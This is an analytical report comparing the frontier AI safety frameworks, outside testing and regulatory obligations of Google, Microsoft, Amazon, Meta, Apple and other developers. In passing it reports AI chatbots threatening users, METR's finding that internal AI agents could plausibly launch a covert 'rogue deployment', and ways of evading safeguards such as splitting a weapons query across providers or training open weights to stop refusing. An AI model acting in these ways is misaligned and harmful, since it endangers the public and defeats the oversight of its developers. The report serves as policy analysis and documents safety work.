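Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 models that Akimitsu counts as frontier models for 2025, or 48%, and American organizations released 68, or 41%. For 2026, the data cover only 23 models through July, too few to calculate reliable shares. The count does not measure the models' quality.

Use on OpenRouter leans further toward China. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity in July 2026, and American developers for 33%. Switching models there is easy, so its customers are more sensitive to price than most people are. Tencent's Hy3 became the eighth most popular model on the service within three days of its release, while it was free, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯AI，翻身了吗？* (2026). The figures also leave out most use inside companies' own products, including the more than 100 trillion tokens a day that WorkBuddy uses. They therefore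 show that Chinese models are popular with cost-conscious developers, but they don't establish that these models handle two-thirds of the world's AI use.

### What the companies have promised and what the state requires

Alibaba and Tencent attended the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, in November 2023. But at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

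In December 2024 Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei were among seventeen companies that signed commitments drawn up by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more about risks, and support safety research. These commitments overlap with those made in Seoul, but they don't require a company to set a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which extra safeguards become necessary. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with such thresholds in July 2025. None of the four platform owners appears to have published such a framework.

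State rules bind them more tightly than these promises do. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to follow national measures on content, training data and personal information. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register with the authorities. The official standard for the assessment requires at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including discrimination and threats to state power. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

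Registration can delay a product. 虎嗅 reports that the hardware for the second Doubao phone was ready about a month before the phone was unveiled and was waiting for approval. On July 15, 2026, China's internet regulator published a list of seven registered AI services that run on phones, including Nubia's version of Doubao, Apple Intelligence and Huawei's Celia. Nubia unveiled the phone the next day.

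These binding rules deal mainly with content, data and consumer protection. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, covers loss of control over AI and help with building weapons, but it is non-binding guidance. The 2023 measures also apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they don't cover someone abroad who downloads an open-weight Qwen or Hunyuan model and trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

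## What each company has promised about safety

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta promised to publish safety frameworks, and all four have done so. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and proposed such policies in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies, not including Apple, that had such a policy by December 2025.

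Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds. Before release, the developer usually tests a model without its safeguards to see whether it reaches any of the thresholds.

### The four policies side by side

The current versions are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* from April 2026, and Amazon's framework from February 2025. Amazon promised to revisit its framework at least once a year but doesn't appear to have published a newer version. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

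| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | CBRN, cyberattacks, autonomy, loss of control, manipulation | CBRN, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| After a threshold | Safeguards and a written safety case before release | Safeguards must bring the risk down to low or medium, or work pauses | No public release without safeguards | Safeguards must bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
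| Internal use | Only for AI research and misalignment risks | No separate rules | Not covered | Regular assessments |
| Who decides | An unnamed "governance function" | Executive officers or their delegates | Senior leadership | Chief AI officer or director of alignment and risk |
| Who checks | Internal reviews; outside experts as needed | Internal audit and the board; outside testers as appropriate | Outside specialists help with testing | Internal compliance team and the board; outside experts where appropriate |
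| If rivals are less careful | Google may accept weaker safeguards | Microsoft may count only the added risk | Amazon counts only help beyond existing tools | No explicit allowance |

Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. One possible cause is misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Microsoft lists loss of control and manipulation as dangers but has no thresholds for either, because it is still researching how to test for them.

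Amazon covers neither, although it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which names both among the four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. The code lets companies give the European Commission a fuller framework than they publish, so Amazon may have a more complete policy that outsiders can't read.

### Where the thresholds lie

Microsoft's and Amazon's biological thresholds differ in how much help a model must give. Microsoft rates a model "critical", its highest level, if the model significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to make and use a known CBRN weapon. Amazon's threshold is harder to reach, since the model must enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. A model that got novices through nine of ten difficult steps would probably count as critical at Microsoft, but Amazon could argue that it hadn't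 reached the threshold.

A model reaches Google's critical level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by its consequences. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, expected deaths would rise from 10 to 100 a year. Google doesn't give a number for "severe", so its staff would have to decide whether 90 more expected deaths a year were enough. In April 2026 Google added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm.

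Meta's test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, such as a small group of people with low or moderate skill becoming able to carry out complex biological or chemical work. Until April 2026, the standard was whether the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, which was much harder to meet because a model could be very helpful without being essential.

Meta also publishes more numbers than the other three. In cybersecurity, a model moves on to harder tests if it solves at least 75% of any category of simple hacking challenges within ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

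1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

This reaches 75% when p is only about 13%, so even a fairly unreliable hacker would trigger further testing. Until Meta finishes the harder tests, it rates the model "high" risk and can't deploy it as planned.

The companies differ most on AI that does AI research. Amazon acts only when a model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models. Google has two thresholds, one for a model that substantially accelerates AI progress and one for a model that automates the work of any Google team that improves AI. Microsoft begins further review when a model can do several days' worth of general work on its own, or most coding tasks as well as an expert. Meta starts earliest, testing a model more closely once it can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours. A model that did 90% of a research team's work could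 therefore face extra scrutiny at Microsoft and Meta but not at Amazon.

### What a company does after a model crosses a threshold

Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, so that it can prepare before a later version of the model reaches one. If a model reaches a critical level, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. They must also protect the model's parameters against theft, because a thief could remove any safeguards trained into the model. For CBRN and cyberattacks, Google recommends security that can withstand insiders and well-resourced criminals, but not the most capable state hackers.

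Microsoft makes the strongest promise about stopping. If it finds a risk it can't reduce enough, it promises to "pause development and deployment" until better safeguards exist. It runs its first screening tests during training, so a pause could come before the model is finished. These tests measure general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering, and only models that do well get the more demanding checks for dangerous capabilities. The screening could miss a model that was unusually good at biology but ordinary at everything else, though Microsoft plans to move toward testing for dangerous capabilities directly.

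Amazon promises not to deploy a model publicly until it has suitable safeguards. It doesn't promise to stop training.

Meta's earlier framework had the word "Stop" beside its critical risk level and "Do not release" beside the high level. The April 2026 version replaced these with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". This is a modest change, because Meta could also resume work under the old policy once it had adequate safeguards, but it removes a clear instruction to halt. As before, Meta has to protect the parameters of a critical model only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The new version also added loss of control as a risk, named the people responsible, and lowered the threshold for rating a model dangerous. More models should therefore trigger Meta's safeguards, but the policy puts more emphasis on continuing to develop and deploy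 them.

### Models that only employees use

A model can be dangerous before it is released. Developers use their strongest models internally to write code and run experiments, and a model that evaded supervision while doing this work could damage the company's security or influence its successors. An employee could also misuse such a model.

Google requires its misuse safeguards only for external release, and considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with insider misuse. Its rules are stricter for models that reach its capability levels for AI research or misalignment. Google must review the risk before employees can use such a model for high-risk work, such as automating AI research or building internal security systems, but not before training the model further.

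Meta promises to regularly assess whether internal use of its models could cause a catastrophe, and to give the relevant authorities summaries "as appropriate". It also acknowledges that loss of control is about as likely with internal use as with any other deployment. Amazon's commitment covers only public deployment. Microsoft's pause clause applies to development, so it could cover internal work, but Microsoft has no separate procedure for deciding whether employees may use a dangerous model.

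### Who decides and who checks

At Meta, either the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk, who reports to the chief AI officer, can approve a release. Naming these roles makes clear who is responsible. But Alexandr Wang became chief AI officer in 2025 when he took charge of the lab that builds Meta's models, so the same person is responsible for competing and for holding a model back. Amazon has a similar problem. When a model crosses a threshold, the testing team reports it to the chief security officer, the lawyers and the head of the team that built the model, and senior leadership makes the final decision.

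Microsoft gives the decision to executives responsible for AI governance, and internal audit and the board oversee the policy. Experts who are independent of the model's developers decide whether to bring in outside testers. This is the clearest separation of roles in the four documents, although all the decision-makers work for Microsoft.

Google doesn't name anyone. The governance section added in its April update is a single paragraph about clear responsibilities and internal reviews. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the stronger security standard but calls the governance section thin. It also objects that Google still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

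None of the four companies gives an outsider the power to block a release. In May 2026, Google and Microsoft agreed to share early versions of their models with the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for testing, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Testers can find a danger the company missed, but under these frameworks the company still decides how to respond.

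### Whether a rival's weaker safeguards can justify a release

Google says most openly that it may accept weaker safeguards, or weaker security for a model's parameters, if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. In that case, it reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

This reasoning makes sense if anyone can already get the same help elsewhere, but a second model can add risk even when it is the safer of the two. Suppose a rival's model refuses 60% of dangerous requests and Google's refuses 80%. Someone who tries only the rival's model gets an answer 40% of the time. If the two models' refusals are independent, someone who tries both gets an answer 52% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.8), so Google's release adds 12 percentage points. It would add nothing only if Google's model refused everything the rival's refused. The rival could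 also use the same argument later, citing Google's release to justify its own.

Microsoft and Amazon reach a similar result by measuring how much a model helps beyond what people already have. Microsoft's comparison includes available open-weight models, and Amazon's includes "publicly available research or existing tools", which could cover a rival's model. So a model that is dangerous on its own might stay below the threshold because another company had already released something nearly as helpful.

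Meta counts an outcome as new if people couldn't achieve it today without general-purpose AI, so another company's dangerous model doesn't make Meta's look safer. Google also defines its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI, but it takes rivals into account when deciding which safeguards are enough.

OpenAI and Anthropic are useful comparisons. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* lists OpenAI's policy of April 2025 and Anthropic's of May 2026 as the current versions. OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model, but it has promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than that rival. Google makes neither promise. Anthropic has committed to outside audits, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). In early 2026, however, Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to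 hold back training until its safeguards were adequate.

### One dangerous model under all four policies

Suppose that tests before release show that a model, without its safeguards, can guide people with no training in biology through most of the work needed to make a known biological weapon. Each company would respond differently:

- **Google** would have to decide whether the help could cause severe harm. If so, staff would add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and monitoring accounts, and write a safety case. If the harm was only significant, Google would still need safeguards but not a safety case. Either way, it could take the safeguards on rival models into account, and its employees could keep training and using the model in the meantime.
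- **Microsoft** would rate the model critical. It would apply its strongest security measures, and executives could approve a release only after safeguards had brought the risk down to low or medium. If that proved impossible, Microsoft would have to pause development as well as deployment.
- **Amazon** would have to decide whether novices could "reliably" make and use the weapon. If they still failed at the last stage, the model might not cross the threshold, and the framework would require no special safeguards. If they succeeded, Amazon couldn't release the model publicly until senior leadership had approved the protections.
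- **Meta** would rate the model high risk, and possibly critical if someone could cause a catastrophe with it before release, for example by stealing it. A public release would require evidence that the model reliably refused dangerous requests, including those designed to get around its safeguards.

In Meta's example of what would count as reliable, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test covering information that could help someone develop biological weapons. Against typical attempts to trick the model, the minimum is 40%. At that minimum, an attacker making three independent attempts would have a 94% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer (1 − 0.4³). This is a low minimum for a model that could help a novice make a weapon, although account monitoring might stop the attacker first and Meta says it may raise the minimum for riskier models.

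Refusals protect even less if the company publishes the model's parameters, because anyone can then train the model to stop refusing. Meta promises to test for this before an open release. Google may make an exception to its security standards if it judges that the benefits of publishing the parameters outweigh the risks.

All four companies could eventually release the model. They differ mainly in what they would do while its safeguards are inadequate. Microsoft promises to stop work on it, whereas Google and Amazon promise only to keep it from the public. Meta would stop development only if continuing was too dangerous.

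### Which commitments each company has joined

| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code of practice, 2025 | Frontier Model Forum | White House Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | Founding member, 2023 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Founding member, 2023 | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Joined in 2024 | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Joined in 2024 | Yes |
| Apple | No | No | No | No |
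| OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Founding members, 2023 | Yes |

The EU code has the most legal weight. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a company can follow the code to show that it complies. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. Meta must still show that it complies with the Act, but by other means. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which developers share research and safety practices, and it has no power to discipline its members.

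The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to reports cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg came up with the accord and circulated the draft. Meta, which turned down a detailed European code, thus helped create a one-page American agreement with no penalties and, at first, no deadlines.

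The six signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The auditors could add something that Google's and Meta's frameworks lack, but much depends on whether they can see the test results and whether anyone publishes their findings.

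Microsoft and Amazon took part in the White House lunch where the chief executives agreed on the accord. Satya Nadella represented Microsoft, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, was also there. Neither company signed the accord, so its year-end steps don't apply to them. This matters less for Microsoft, whose framework already includes internal audit and board oversight, though it doesn't require an outside auditor. Amazon's framework includes none of the three.

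Apple didn't sign the accord either. It came closest to a promise about severe risks in July 2024, when it joined the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had obtained from other AI companies a year earlier. Those included testing models for biological and cyber dangers before release. Apple also describes safety testing in its technical reports, but it hasn't published thresholds or explained what would lead it to hold back a model. These omissions were easier to defend when Apple's models ran mostly on phones and were well behind the frontier than they are now that the new Siri sends its hardest requests to a much larger model.

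### What California's law makes binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it, including rules for assessing catastrophic risks from internal use;
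- explain any important change to the framework within 30 days;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarizing the risk assessment and the role of any outside testers;
- send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use;
- report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger;
- protect employees who report catastrophic dangers.

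The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each company sets its own thresholds for how capable a model must be before the company has to act, and the state can penalize it for not following them. The law doesn't require an outside audit.

This gives companies a reason to be vague. Breaking a firm promise to stop training could lead to a penalty, while a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards is hard to break. Meta removed the word "Stop" three months after the law took effect, but it also added several numerical tests, so legal caution can't explain the whole revision. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about as much revenue as Meta took in every two minutes in the third quarter. The bigger deterrent is probably a public case accusing a company of misleading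 people about catastrophic risks.

The size limit may also leave out some important models. On a rough estimate, the first stage of training Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half of California's limit. Later training counts too, so the finished model could still exceed it. The EU presumes that a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations poses serious risks, which would include MAI-Base-2. Microsoft has promised to screen any model that falls under either law, or under a similar one in New York, so on this estimate its framework should apply to MAI-Base-2 even if California's law doesn't.

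### Who is responsible for another company's model

Platform owners distribute many frontier models that they didn't train, and their frameworks mostly leave those models out.

| Product | Who trained the model | Published framework that applies | Who can monitor its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Azure | OpenAI | OpenAI's | Microsoft |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Mainly Amazon |
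| The largest model in Siri | Apple, possibly with Google | Google's if it is a Google model, otherwise none | Neither company over time |

Microsoft's framework covers another developer's model only if Microsoft has substantially retrained it, using more than a third of the computing power used in its original training. If Microsoft doesn't know the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The 16,000 chips that trained MAI-Base-2 could perform that many operations in about two and a half days. Ordinary customization for Copilot would take far less computing power, so OpenAI remains responsible for testing its models for severe dangers.

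Microsoft still has a broader policy for all its AI products. *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company has reorganized its internal standard around models, platform services and applications. This division is sensible because OpenAI knows most about what its model can do, while Microsoft decides which emails the model can read, which actions it can take, and whether a person has to approve them.

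Amazon limits its framework to frontier models "developed by Amazon". Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which describes its risk management for an international reporting program, also concentrates on its own Nova models. Amazon's public commitments on severe risks therefore cover the models that matter least to its AI business. Anthropic tests Claude before Amazon offers it, and customers must accept Anthropic's usage rules.

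Monitoring is harder to divide. Amazon has told Bedrock customers that the developers of the models can't see their prompts, which reassures businesses with confidential data but means Anthropic has to rely on Amazon to notice misuse. Someone planning an attack could break the work into thirty harmless-looking questions and send ten to Claude through Bedrock, ten through Google Cloud and ten directly to Anthropic, so that no company would see all thirty. Anthropic gets nearly half its revenue through cloud marketplaces, so this affects a large part of its business.

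Siri is the least clear case, because Apple and Google haven't explained who built the model that runs in Google's data centers. Google's framework defines an external deployment as a release to anyone outside Google, so if Google supplied a frontier model for Siri, it should have assessed that model before Apple received it. If Apple trained the model itself and only refined it with Gemini's answers, Google's framework doesn't apply, and Apple has no framework of its own.

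Siri's privacy protections also limit how well Apple and Google can detect misuse after release. Google shouldn't be able to read the requests, and Apple's servers discard them after answering. Apple can block a single dangerous question with a filter, but it can't search past conversations for a pattern across many questions. The model's refusals therefore matter more in Siri than in a service that keeps records.

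The law assigns responsibility mainly to whoever trained the model. California's duties fall on that company, not on a cloud provider that offers the model to customers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model becomes responsible as a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Microsoft adopted the same proportion. If Apple's version of a Gemini model required less than that, Google would remain the developer under EU law. Companies can also divide safety duties by contract, for example by requiring a cloud provider to report suspicious accounts to the lab within a day. The companies haven't published terms that would show whether Apple, Amazon or Microsoft has such a duty.

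## Whether the promises are kept, and whether owning a platform makes a developer more careful

The frameworks leave nearly every important decision to the companies that wrote them, so their value depends on how those companies behave. Outsiders can check some of that behavior, such as whether a safety report came out on time and what independent testers could do. Outsiders know much more about Google and Meta than about Microsoft, Amazon and Apple.

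### The latest safety grades

The most detailed recent rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on the American school scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. Each company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas.

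| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | C- |
| Safety framework | B- | C+ | C | C- | D- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance | B | C | C- | D+ | D- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | 2.66 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 2.01 (C) | 1.32 (D+) | 0.87 (D-) |

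Google matched the two independent labs on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities. Its largest gap with Anthropic was in governance, which covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticizing the company. Every company did badly on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

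Microsoft, Amazon and Apple have no grades because the institute chooses companies mainly by how well their models rank. AI Lab Watch (2025), a project run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Microsoft 3% in July 2025, compared with 5% for Meta, 17% for OpenAI, 21% for Google DeepMind and 27% for Anthropic. Those scores predate Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Base-2 models, so they are a poor guide to the company's conduct today.

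### What the grades can't measure

The institute can't verify what companies tell it, and acknowledges it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that just publishes little about its practices. A secretive company may therefore be more careful than its grade suggests. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic answered the questionnaire, but Alibaba didn't.

Two of the 37 indicators also reward cooperation with the institute, one for answering its questionnaire and the other for endorsing the October 2025 statement it organized against building superintelligence. Reviewers could weight each indicator however they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Small differences in the scores therefore mean little. OpenAI's grade is a C+ in the institute's text but a C in its table.

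The grades also cover models the companies have since replaced, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. After the previous edition came out, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the company would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities".

Another rating, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scores twelve companies on 65 criteria taken partly from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It assesses the text of their policies, so a company could score well without following its own rules.

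### Late safety reports and the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Developers usually release a model with a model card or system card, which describes the model and its safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without one. According to TIME, Google offered the model to all its free users within days. On April 3, Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, said that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that a card would follow with the full launch. The card came out 22 days after the release and had only a short section on safety. Google added detailed results on April 28. They showed that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking, though Google didn't consider it dangerous.

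In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, said Google had violated the spirit of one commitment by reporting its tests late and had explicitly violated another by not disclosing whether governments took part in testing.

The second charge is stronger because the Seoul commitments, though they set no deadline for publishing results, do require companies to explain how outsiders, including governments, help assess risks. In April, Fortune (2025) asked Google whether American or British government evaluators had received the model, and got no direct answer. Months later, Google told TIME that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, but only after the release. By then, the institute's tests could not influence the decision to release it.

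Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through "rigorous safety checks". It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as private testers.

OpenAI's record that year was not clearly better. It released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model wasn't at the frontier. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

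Reporting has improved since then. Google published a separate report assessing Gemini 3 Pro against its framework, and disclosed that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, though it described the changes. Meta's report on Muse Spark is much more detailed than its Llama 4 card. According to the report, the model reached Meta's "high" risk level for chemical and biological weapons before Meta added safeguards. Amazon published test results for Nova Premier in 2025 and found the model below all its thresholds.

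Google would now risk a penalty under California's SB 53 for a 22-day delay, and calling a model "experimental" would be a weak defense if hundreds of millions of people could use it.

### What outside testers were allowed to do

The Future of Life Institute also collected details of the tests that outsiders ran before each release.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
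| Outside testers | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Eight, including Apollo, SecureBio and Scale AI | Several, including Apollo, SecureBio and the US and UK governments | UK government |
| Deepest access | Safety filters turned off | Version not trained to refuse | Version not trained to refuse | Early versions, with the model's reasoning visible |
| Longest test | Two to three weeks | Not stated | Two to three weeks | Not stated |
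| Publication | Google's summary | Meta summarized at least some findings | Testers could publish after OpenAI's review | Testers could publish after Anthropic's review |
| Finished before wide internal use | Not stated | Yes | No | Not stated |

What a test can reveal depends on the tester's access to the model. If Google turns off its filters but the model itself still refuses dangerous requests, the tester may not be able to tell whether the model could answer them. A version without refusal training removes most of that doubt.

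Meta did better than OpenAI in one respect, because its outside tests ended before employees began using the model widely. But one of the testers, Scale AI, is hardly independent, because Meta owns 49% of it. Google and OpenAI pay testers too, though both say the payments don't depend on the results.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an outside evaluator, test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored the models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

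The companies couldn't veto the report, but they could redact private information, and they could leave the project without METR telling the public. METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decisions, including which redactions to contest. Microsoft and Amazon aren't among the four participants, and because companies could leave without disclosure, the public can't tell whether the two declined, withdrew or were never invited. METR has previously worked with Amazon on a pilot assessment.

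Anthropic allowed an even closer examination that autumn. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. For METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster.

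This disagreement became public because Anthropic let METR check its judgment. No platform owner appears to have allowed a similar public review of whether its models had crossed a threshold, so a clean record at Google or Microsoft may only reflect less scrutiny.

### Promises that companies weakened

The institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that this voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

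Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. One reviewer answered that the retreat by Anthropic, the company most closely associated with such promises, had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They can both be right, because a pause by one developer may do little to slow the others, but once each company's restraint depends on what its rivals do, no company is obliged to pause first.

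Microsoft still promises to pause if it can't reduce a risk enough. That promise hasn't been tested publicly, because Microsoft has never announced that one of its own models reached the company's highest risk level.

### Why a platform owner could afford to be careful

A platform owner has income besides what its AI models bring in. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion between July and September 2026, nearly all of it from its models. If a delayed release cost it a tenth of its sales for a month, it would lose about $570 million, with no other business to make up for it. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, which a month's delay to Muse would hardly affect.

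Google held back LaMDA in 2021 and 2022, when search profits were secure and no rival had a popular chatbot. Its income was no smaller in March 2025, yet it offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to everyone before publishing a safety report. The clearest recent case of restraint came from Anthropic, which has no such income. In April 2026, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software.

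An established company has more reputation to lose. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value after Bard made a mistake about a telescope. That is a strong incentive to avoid embarrassing errors that investors can see immediately. But if a company skipped testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, investors might not find out, and so might never react.

Large companies are also attractive targets for lawsuits, but the damages are small relative to their revenue. The institute cites a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, about 13 hours of the company's revenue. An injunction or a new law could cost Meta far more.

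Google, Microsoft and Amazon employ thousands of security specialists, which should help them protect a model's parameters from theft. But a large staff doesn't guarantee good security. After Chinese hackers read senior American officials' email in 2023, the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft promised to put security ahead of new features.

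### Why it might be less careful

A company that can release a model to its existing users within days is under pressure to do so before a rival does. In February 2023, when Microsoft added an OpenAI model to Bing, Satya Nadella said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". The chatbot soon insulted and threatened some users, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. The New York Times later reported that Microsoft had tested an early version in India without approval from the safety board it had set up with OpenAI, an independent lab. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it.

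At the same error rate, a product with more users also makes more mistakes. Suppose one AI answer in a million is seriously harmful and each user sees ten answers a month. A start-up with 2 million users would produce 20 seriously harmful answers a month, while a search engine with 2 billion would produce 20,000. Google had a mild version of this problem in May 2024, when AI Overviews suggested putting glue on pizza soon after its US-wide launch.

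Reach matters less for some catastrophic risks, because someone who wants help making a weapon will look for the most useful model, whether or not it comes with their phone. But it matters a great deal for prompt injection, because the same attack could work on hundreds of millions of phones.

Safety staff at a platform owner work for a company whose main business is something else. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, partly because they didn't think one company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused. Anthropic, by contrast, has a trust that can choose most of its board. Ownership itself most plausibly affects safety through this lack of independence, which fits Google's low governance grade.

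OpenAI's history shows that an independent lab can have the same conflict. Jan Leike, who co-led its research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's leaders can also overrule its internal safety advisers.

### What so few companies can show

In the Future of Life Institute's ratings, the three platform owners it graded (Google, Meta and Alibaba) average 1.40, slightly above the 1.32 average for the five independent labs, which don't own large platforms. Of those five, OpenAI and Anthropic average 2.47, while Z.ai scored 0.88, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33. Comparing the platform owners with only OpenAI and Anthropic therefore makes the evidence against them look stronger than it is.

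Chance could easily produce a difference this small. There are 56 ways to pick three of these eight companies, and in 25 of them the three score at least as well as the platform owners. These figures leave out the ninth company, xAI, which scored 0.65. It is hard to classify because its owner, SpaceX, also owns X. The platform owners trail the independent labs by an average of 1.21 to 1.32 if xAI counts as a platform owner, but lead by 1.40 to 1.21 if it counts as an independent lab.

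The missing companies could also change the result. The average for platform owners would fall to 0.95 if Microsoft, Amazon and Apple each scored 0.5, and rise to 1.70 if each scored 2.0.

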